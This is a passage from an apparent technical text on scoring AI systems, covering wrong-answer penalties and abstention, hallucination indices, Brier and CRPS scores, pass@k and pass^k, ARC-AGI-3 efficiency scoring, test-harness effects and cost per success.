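B leads on accuracy, and A leads under either penalty. At a penalty of 3, B would have done better to decline all 100 questions and score 0. A and B tie when 55 − 5L = 67 − 33L, at a penalty L of about 0.43, which corresponds to a confidence target of 30%. If B did exactly as well as A on the 60 questions that A answered, it got 12 of the remaining 40 right, or 30%, so guessing on those 40 raised its score only if the confidence target was below 30%.

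The same rule can be written as a reward for abstaining, with 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. At t = 0.75, A then scores 55 + 40 × 0.75 = 85 and B scores 67. Systems always rank in the same order as under the penalty, but the gap here shrinks from 72 points to 18 and no score is negative. A reader who sees only one version could misjudge how far apart the systems are.

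Several national exams penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, and that the penalty should go into mainstream benchmarks instead of special hallucination tests that few people look at. When the prompt states the confidence target, a single model can in principle do best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer will suit some evaluators, and one that rarely declines will suit others.

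The 2026 paper tests this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. It compares each model's ordinary answers with those it gives under a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Each cell gives the average score per question, first for ordinary answers and then for answers given with the method.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule in prompt | Penalty 1, no rule in prompt | Penalty 1, rule in prompt |
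|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method for all four models, while one who used a penalty of 1 would have adopted it for all four. This was true even when the prompt did not mention the penalty. Stating the penalty in the prompt mainly raised the scores of the ordinary answers, most of all for Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues also report that the method raised accuracy slightly when the prompt told models always to guess. However, they changed the method for that case by having the model pick the better of its two answers, so the result is not evidence about the effect of declining.

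### Three indices from one set of answers

The main score of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, includes a penalty for wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident and a warning that a wrong answer is worse than none, but it doesn't specify a confidence threshold.

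A language model then puts each reply into one of four classes. For a question about the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these four classes and n is their total, the three indices are

accuracy = c / n

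net score = 100 × (c − i) / n

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The net score's penalty of 1 implies a confidence target of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong. Of System A's 60 answers, 5 were wrong, or 8%, but its hallucination rate is 5/45, or 11%. System B's hallucination rate is 33/33, or 100%, as it must be for any system that always answers and earns no partial marks.

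When the benchmark appeared, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the highest net score, 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that declined every question would have come fourth, because only three of the 36 models scored above zero. They add that no real model came close to doing this, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

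Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In November 2026 its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked a different model first on each index. The three indices come from the same counts, so any two determine the third, and the figures marked "about" below are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
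|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | **68%** | 46 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | **54** | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 48% at most | 46 at most | **4%** |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, but it answered wrongly on about 22% of the questions, against about 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon a score of about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. That comparison may be unfair to Claude Fable 5.1, which might have declined more often if the prompt had stated the penalty.

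The hallucination rate should never be reported alone, because the easiest way to lower it is to refuse to answer. The model that led on this index in June 2026 had only 1 billion parameters, too few to store many facts. A model that gets 5 questions right and 2 wrong and declines the other 93 has a hallucination rate of 2%, far below System A's 11%, but is almost useless as a source of information. Some safety tests have a similar weakness, because a classifier that labels everything "unsafe" can get a good F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

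The hallucination rate can also rise when a system gets better. Suppose System A learns the answers to 20 of the 40 questions it had declined, and nothing else changes. It now has 75 right, 5 wrong and 20 declined, and its net score at a penalty of 1 rises from 50 to 70. But its hallucination rate rises from 11% to 20%, because the same five errors are now out of 25 failures instead of 45.

### Who sets the threshold, and whether models follow it

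The choice between A and B depends on whether the confidence target is above 30%, so someone has to set that target. Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues call this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. Inventing what an acronym stands for, for example, does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift. They accept a somewhat arbitrary, or even random, target as long as the prompt states it.

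Stating the confidence target makes a test fair to the models, but customers still have to decide which target matters to them. Reporting scores at several targets helps, because readers can find the one closest to their own situation. A customer who knows what errors cost can use those costs to set a pass mark. Stating a target also makes the test less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues concede, because people rarely specify one when they ask a question. A model may follow the target in a test and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. The three categories of right, wrong and declined also leave no room for a hedged answer such as "I think it was in autumn".

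A more serious worry is that models may not respond to the target at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated target of 75%, all twelve scored worse on short factual questions than a system that always declines, and they declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

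That 91% alone does not show that the models were obeying the rule. When Moon kept the new line and raised the target from 50% to 90%, which should have made the models more cautious, the abstention rate fell by 0.8 points. Without the line, it fell by 5.5 points. Some models declined a question at a low target and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their belief about the answer stayed the same. In one model, up to 40% of the questions showed this inconsistency.

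Misjudging their own knowledge was only part of the models' problem. In another test, Moon told each model how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so it only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means switching exactly where the rule requires, the models averaged 0.04.

Larger models do respond to the target, though not enough. The four in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the target rose, with one exception, but their ordinary answers all scored below zero at targets of 75% and 90%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar problem on hard science questions. As the stated penalty grew, models kept answering and their average scores fell well below zero. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer did not help.

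The wording of a prompt can also affect how often a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt written for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. This is reasonable in a study of how confidence affects behaviour, but in a benchmark it would be unclear whether a low score came from the model or the prompt.

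A score under a stated penalty therefore depends on both what a model knows and how it responds to the instructions. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the target, and which questions it chooses to answer. Training might eventually produce models that follow any target, as Kalai and colleagues hope. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) pursues this goal using the same penalty formula as a training reward, but it cites an argument that a single model lacks the capacity to do its best under every penalty at once. When Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a few targets, the model did not follow other targets consistently.

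The evaluator, rather than the model, can also apply the threshold. The model answers every question and gives a measure of its confidence, and the evaluator counts only answers with confidence above t. Raising t can then only reduce the number of answers counted. In Moon's experiments, this method did better than the "I abstain" line at a target of 50% when Moon corrected the models' confidence using graded answers to the same questions. When the correction came from different questions, the method did worse than the line at a target of 75%. Because the method depends on the quality of the confidence measure, that measure needs its own score.

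### Scoring a stated confidence

The usual way to score stated confidence is the Brier score, which came up earlier in the dispute over emergent abilities. Let q be a system's stated confidence, and let a be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (q − a)², and lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a system gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is

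p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, saying 50% gives 0.25 and saying 100% gives 0.30. The plain distance between confidence and outcome is not a proper score. Its expected value is 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a false 100%, so it rewards exaggeration.

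The Brier score is closely related to confidence targets. Suppose a user accepts answers only above a confidence threshold t, loses t for each wrong answer accepted, and loses 1 − t for each right answer turned away. These are the stakes of the penalty rule, scaled by 1 − t. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, the loss for an answer with stated confidence q is q²/2 if it is wrong and (1 − q)²/2 if it is right, which is half the Brier score. Using the Brier score therefore gives every confidence target equal weight. The evaluator does not have to pick a target, but equal weighting may not match any particular user's needs. For example, a hospital that would never act on an answer below 95% confidence has little interest in how a system behaves around 30%.

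*Calibration*, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, is a narrower property, and some benchmarks report calibration error. Kalai and colleagues note that a model which is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but also states 0% has the worst possible error. The Brier score is more informative in some cases. A system that is right on 60% of questions and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24 because it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

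The Brier score has the first of those two problems, since a system that gives an absurd answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding a point for a correct answer, so that the total is a − (q − a)². For a system that honestly states its chance p of being right, the expected total is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. This does not work with every proper rule. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If that penalty replaces the Brier term, an answer given with an accurate 50% confidence has an expected total of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and given 0% confidence.

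Damani and colleagues used their combined score to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require several facts. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the same model trained only for correctness, so rewarding honest confidence barely reduced accuracy, at least in this model. Training with the combined score also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. On other sets of questions, the gap shrank less, from 0.46 to 0.21.

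### Scoring a whole distribution

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as next month's number of measles cases, and a single probability covers only one yes-or-no question about it. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) grades the whole range of possibilities. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most z, and y is the value that occurs, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

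where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each level z, the part inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will it be at most z?". CRPS adds these up over every possible level, and lower is again better.

The Brier score and CRPS can rank the same forecasts differently. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of 100 cases and a 20% chance of 40, while another gives a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 10,000. There turn out to be 100. For the question of whether there will be more than 50 cases, the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.04 and the second a perfect 0, because the score doesn't depend on how far above 50 a forecast goes. On CRPS, the first scores 0.2² × 60 = 2.4 and the second 0.1² × 9,900 = 99.

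Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found this disagreement on a large scale. They froze computer-played games of Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires, and gave language models a written report on the state of each game. The models then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a nation's treasury would exceed its earlier level, and gave numerical forecasts as five percentiles. For each type of question, Merrill and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' general capability, measured by a composite of benchmark scores, and the quality of their forecasts. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

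| Forecasts | Score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Numerical questions, furthest ahead | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Numerical questions where decline is common | Brier, derived from the percentiles | +0.50 |
| The same forecasts as in the row above | CRPS | −0.51 |

The first two rows could differ because the questions differ, but that can't explain the difference between the last two. For those, Merrill and colleagues took one set of numerical forecasts, calculated from each the probability that the quantity would exceed its median outcome, and scored that probability with the Brier score. Capability looked like an advantage under one rule and a handicap under the other, even though the forecasts were identical. The choice of metric reversed the direction of the trend here, whereas in the earlier dispute over emergent abilities it changed the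 shape of an upward trend.

The high estimates are the cause. More capable models detect rapid growth sooner and raise their 90th percentile in response, but leave their low estimates unchanged. If the growth then ends, the high estimate is far above the outcome. Simulated epidemics showed the same reversal, with a correlation of −0.62. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the accelerating growth with steady growth and kept the crash. The reversal also appeared in data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but those three cases are weaker evidence of how often models fail this way, because the researchers chose them knowing that a turning point had occurred. For measles, they used every suitable season from 1928 to 1962, and more capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

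Most of these real-world tests gave the models numbers with no indication of what they measured. When the prompt named the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, naming the country made no difference, even though the models could identify the crisis when asked about it directly. The result is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will forecast when the prompt identifies the data.

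Changing the yes-or-no question did not reveal the problem on the measles data, where Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes. The more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine, but the weaker ones still had better CRPS. The more capable models' extra penalty under CRPS must come mostly from thresholds above that range, at case counts so high that few people would think to ask about them. Merrill and colleagues recommend either CRPS or a series of Brier scores at high thresholds, but on this evidence the series would have to extend well beyond normal outcomes.

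Whether the more capable models were worse depends on how the forecast will be used. In the measles data, the outcome should have fallen below the 90th percentile 90% of the time. On average it did so only 21% of the time, but the more capable models came closer to 90%, so they were better calibrated by this measure. CRPS measures errors in numbers of cases, so a few very large overshoots can outweigh many small improvements. That suits a health agency that buys vaccine in proportion to the high estimate. An agency that only needs to know whether cases will exceed the number of hospital beds would do better with the Brier score at that number, and with the more capable model.

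## Counting repeated attempts, actions and cost

Language models rarely respond the same way twice, so evaluators often run a system several times on each task and must decide how to count the repeats. Most scores also leave out the actions, computing power and money that the runs use, so two systems can get the same score even if one uses ten times as much as the other.

### Average success, any success and every success

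Suppose a system makes n runs at a task and succeeds in c of them. Its *average success* is c/n. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is *pass@k*, and the chance that all k succeed is *pass^k*. An evaluator can estimate both from the same n runs, as long as n is at least k:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. C(n − c, k) counts the picks that contain only failures, and C(c, k) counts those that contain only successes. The evaluator calculates each value for every task, then averages over the tasks.

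The coding agent in the opening example repaired program 8 in two of its five runs. Those runs form ten pairs, of which three contain only failures and one contains only successes, so pass@2 is 70% and pass^2 is 10%. Putting the observed success rate of 40% into the formulas for independent runs would instead give 1 − 0.6² = 64% and 0.4² = 16%. On average, this method makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high, because the success rate is an estimate from five runs and raising an estimate to a power turns its random error into a bias.

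For all ten programs together, the agent's results are:

| Attempts, k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 68% | 80% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| pass^k | 68% | 56% | 49% | 44% | 40% |

The estimator for pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), in which Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced OpenAI's Codex. Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when at least one of 100 attempts had to be correct. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was below 25% on the retail tasks. The 2025 successor, τ²-bench, also uses pass^k.

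Two systems with the same average success rate can be very different products. For example, a *fixed* system might always solve the same half of the tasks and never solve the rest, while a *coin-flip* system solves each task on half of its attempts.

| System | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-flip | 50% | 94% | 6% |

If a system always gets the same result on a task, its owner learns nothing new by repeating the run. A system that succeeds half the time, independently on each run, has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of failing four times in a row and the same chance of succeeding four times in a row.

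*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) reports a similar result with real models. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after training that rewards correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models had the higher pass@k when k was large. The same experiment can therefore support the conclusion that training improved the models or that it narrowed what they could solve. Very large values of k need some care, however, because a system that guesses short numerical answers will eventually guess correctly.

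### Choosing between pass@k and pass^k

A customer benefits from pass@k only if something, such as a set of tests for code, can pick out a right result. Suppose a system succeeds in 10% of its attempts and makes up to ten, so its pass@10 is 65%. The customer's checker accepts every right result but also 10% of the wrong ones, and the customer keeps the first result it accepts. The customer then gets a right result 46% of the time, a wrong one 42% of the time, and nothing in the remaining 12%. More attempts raise pass@k towards 100%, but the customer's chance of a right result cannot exceed 53%, because the checker accepts nine wrong results for every ten right ones.

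An attacker usually needs no separate checker, since a break-in either works or doesn't. For tasks where one success does harm, the relevant index is pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts an attacker could make. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% within four attempts on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled programs do. Evaluators can most easily go wrong when success rates are low. If each attempt works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, but an evaluator who makes ten runs has a 90% chance of seeing none. The estimator above can't give pass@100 from those ten runs, because it needs at least 100.

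Pass^k is the better choice when every failure counts, as with an agent that issues refunds to customers. Evaluators make the same choice when they set a reliability level for measures based on task length. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* gives a recent example of pass^k. On AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark that asks for figures from real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. The published score does not show the model's average success rate, which could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed every attempt at the other questions, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once.

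A pass@k score also needs a definition of k. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a pass@2 of about 76% on a set of visual puzzles for a model with 75 million parameters. The method reranks candidate answers, so k here counts the answers the system submits, and it may have generated many more.

### Counting failures before a success

An evaluator can let a system keep trying until it succeeds and count its failures, instead of fixing k. In *Intelligence Test*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose this count as a measure of intelligence for any system and any task. They base it on natural selection, in which a species survives if one of its members finds the answer before all of them have died.

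Let X be the number of failures before the first success on a task drawn from the test. Then pass@k is the chance that X is less than k, so the distribution of X contains the same information as pass@k for every k. The mean of X equals the sum of 1 − pass@k over all k from 1 upwards. Zhan and colleagues grade systems by whether the mean and the variance of X are finite:

| Level | Mean of X | Variance of X | How fast the chance of x failures falls |
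|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | infinite | infinite | more slowly than 1/x² |
| Capable | finite | infinite | between 1/x² and 1/x³ |
| Autonomous | finite | finite | faster than 1/x³ |

The last column follows from whether the infinite sums for the mean and variance are finite. If the chance of x failures falls as 1/x^α, the terms in the mean shrink as x/x^α, and their sum is finite only when α is above 2. The variance involves x² in place of x, so it is finite only when α is above 3. In practice, the evaluator plots the chance of x failures against x on logarithmic axes and estimates α from the slope.

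On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Zhan and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier was Limited, a basic neural network was Capable, and a network designed for images came close to Autonomous. On harder image tasks, every model they tested was Limited, with α around 1.7 or below on the two tasks that involved matching a picture to a description. They also rated most search, recommendation and language systems Limited, a level they describe as comparable to blindly enumerating the possible answers. Larger models had steeper slopes. Extending that trend, they projected that a system would need 10²⁶ parameters to be Autonomous on general language tasks, and that it would take 70 years for hardware to support one.

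The first of the grading's several weaknesses is that it treats finite quantities as infinite. A digit classifier can fail at most nine times, because there are only ten digits, so the mean and variance of X are finite for all three MNIST classifiers. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and compare it to treating the sun as infinitely far away when measuring objects on Earth. The comparison is reasonable for a search through millions of documents but much less so for ten digits.

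The test calculates the number of failures from a ranking instead of observing repeated attempts. The model scores each possible answer, and every answer that ranks above a single reference answer counts as a failure, even if it is correct. Zhan and colleagues prove that this can only overstate the number of failures, but the overstatement could be enormous for a task such as writing, where thousands of answers may be acceptable. The ranking also leaves out anything a system might learn from one failure before it tries again.

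The levels can also put systems in an order that few users would want. If a system has the same independent chance p of success on every attempt, X has mean (1 − p)/p and variance (1 − p)/p². Both are finite for any p above zero, so the coin-flip system, which averages one failure, is Autonomous. A system with a one-in-a-million chance at every task is also Autonomous, although it averages almost a million failures. The fixed system always solves half of the tasks, but it is Limited because it never solves the other half.

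Tasks on which a system almost never succeeds can give it a Limited grade. Suppose that success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks in a test. Average success is 50%, but the chance of exactly x failures before the first success is 1/((x + 1)(x + 2)). This falls as 1/x², so the mean number of failures is infinite. A designer who removed the hardest tasks could move the same system from Limited to Autonomous.

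That helps to explain why the grades were so little help in predicting what language models would soon do. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A system could score 98% on its first attempt and still be Limited if it would never solve the other 2%.

### Efficiency as a definition of intelligence

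Failed attempts are one resource that a test can count. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), argued for counting what a system needs in order to learn. Skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, on this view, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or more training data. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and its experience. Roughly, the measure averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

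difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The top line is large when a task is unlike anything the system has met before. If two systems with the same prior knowledge become equally good at a new game, the one that needed fewer rounds to learn it is more intelligent. Chollet's formal version measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs. No general method can compute those lengths, so practical tests need a substitute.

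Chollet's first substitute was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the test taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The small number of examples limits how much experience each puzzle provides, but the score is just the share of puzzles solved. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the third version of the benchmark, which includes efficiency in the score.

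ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The technical report discusses data, time, computing power and risk as resources an index might count, and uses the number of actions to stand for all of them.

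### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

For each level l that the system completes, let a be the number of actions it used and h the human baseline. The level score in the technical report is

S_l = min(1.15, h/a)²

and a level that the system does not complete scores 0. If a game has n levels and the system completes the first k, the game score is the smaller of two numbers:

E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

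The first number prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. The second is an average that gives later levels more weight. The total score is the mean of E over all games.

The report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the maximum score for a level. The formula as printed allows 1.15² = 1.32, so the limit evidently applies after the squaring. On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, a system that uses 20 scores 100%, one that uses 40 scores 25%, and one that uses 200 scores 1%. A system that finds a shortcut and uses 10 scores 115%.

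Consider a whole game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 |

The weighted scores add up to 1.00 + 2.30 + 1.92 + 1.00 = 6.22. Dividing by 15 gives 41%, which is below the 67% limit (10/15) for completing four levels. With the formula as printed, level 2 would score 1.32 before weighting, and the game would score 44%.

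The human baseline comes from paid members of the public in San Francisco, who each played a game once without having seen it before. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the players who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of players did. At launch, it used the second-best player's count and capped level scores at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the rules changed because an unlucky early choice made the old baseline impossible to match on at least one level, and because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point.

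ARC Prize also states that people can solve 100% of the games. This is true by construction, because it included a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level. In the data it released for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The 100% figure is like pass@k and the 42% figure is like average success, and a model's score is not comparable with either. The Decoder warned at launch that ARC-AGI-3 does not measure machines and people on the same scale.

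Because the baseline leaves out players who gave up or got stuck, it can depend on very few people. Only two of the twelve people who played the public game sp80 finished it, and the slower of those two is the baseline for every AI system on the last level.

### Objections to the formula

Squaring has drawn criticism because players get no instructions, so exploration is part of the task. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that takes twice as many actions as a human gets only 25% of the credit. ARC Prize chose the square because a simple ratio would give that system 50%, which it considered too generous. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system finishes all five levels of a game with twice the baseline actions, and another plays the first three levels at human efficiency and then gets stuck. Squaring gives the first system 25% and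 the second 40%. Without squaring, the first would score 50% and the second would still score 40%. Readers cannot tell from a low score alone whether a system got stuck early or finished slowly.

The cut-off has a larger effect than the technical report acknowledges. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The report calls the loss negligible, because a system that slow could earn at most 4% for that level. But the levels come in order, so a stopped system also loses every later level. A system that needs six times the human median on the first level and then matches it on the other four would score 94% without the cut-off and 0% with it. Such a slow start is plausible in a game without instructions.

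The formula also leaves out thinking and prior experience, which both matter in the debate about intelligence. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* notes, only actions in the game count, so a system can simulate thousands of moves before making one without penalty. Experience gained before the test doesn't count either, although Chollet's definition puts it in the denominator. A developer could train a model on huge numbers of similar games and get an efficient player that learned very little during the test.

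ARC Prize has seen signs of such training on its earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles in which numbers stood for colours, the model's reasoning used the correct colours, though the prompt didn't mention them or name the benchmark. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private and makes them unlike the public ones. It also aims to report only on systems not specially prepared for the benchmark. These measures make preparation harder, but outsiders can't inspect what went into a closed model's training.

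Because of the limits, scores at the top of the scale don't show how efficient a system is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Yet it scored 98.6%, slightly less than a system would score by exactly matching the baseline on every level. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but it now finds that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

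### Scores under two test setups

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Within eight months several models scored near 100%, though their exact scores depend on the test setup. In ARC Prize's standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. Another setup, the *provider adapter*, uses features from the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

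| Model | Released | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

In the last two rows, GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the adapted setup, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points in the standard one. The near-perfect November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not specify the setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra used an adapter. The standard scores come from two articles Zvi Mowshowitz published in November 2026: *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

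Listing a single score for each model makes progress hard to judge. ARC Prize's list has GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the first score used the standard setup and the second used the adapted one. In the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still an extraordinary improvement for two months but more than a third below the maximum. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for centring its launch on the higher figure.

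OpenAI had objected in July to the standard setup, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the official score of 7.8% with the 38.3% that OpenAI obtained by keeping the reasoning and condensing old context. OpenAI titled its own account *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two scores may not come from the same games. On one public game where no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

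Chollet replied that general settings are fair if every customer can use them, nobody developed them for the benchmark, and the settings and their cost are clearly reported. Software written for particular games is different because its developers supply part of the skill. In the technical report's example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without help and 97.1% with a setup that researchers had built around a few public games. The benefit did not transfer to another game, where the model scored 0% with and without the setup.

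In both of ARC Prize's setups, the score depends on the setup as well as the model. The standard setup is better for a researcher comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted one is better for a customer who will use the developer's memory features.

### Success against cost

The simplest measure of cost is *cost per task*, the total cost of the runs divided by the number of tasks. Dividing that by the success rate gives the cost per success. If one system costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, it costs $2 per success. A system that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $5.56 per success.

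The cheaper system is the better buy if a checker can catch its failures and its results vary from run to run. If it costs $1 per attempt and has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, allowing up to four attempts raises its success rate to 94% at an average cost of $1.88 per task. That beats the expensive system on both success rate and cost. If it instead solves the same half of the tasks every time, its success rate stays at 50% and its average cost rises to $2.50 per task, because it makes four attempts at every task it can't solve.

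Undetected failures change the calculation again. If each one costs the customer L dollars and each system gets a single attempt per task, the cheap system costs 1 + 0.5L dollars per task on average, and the expensive one costs 5 + 0.1L. The expensive system becomes the better choice once a failure costs more than $10.

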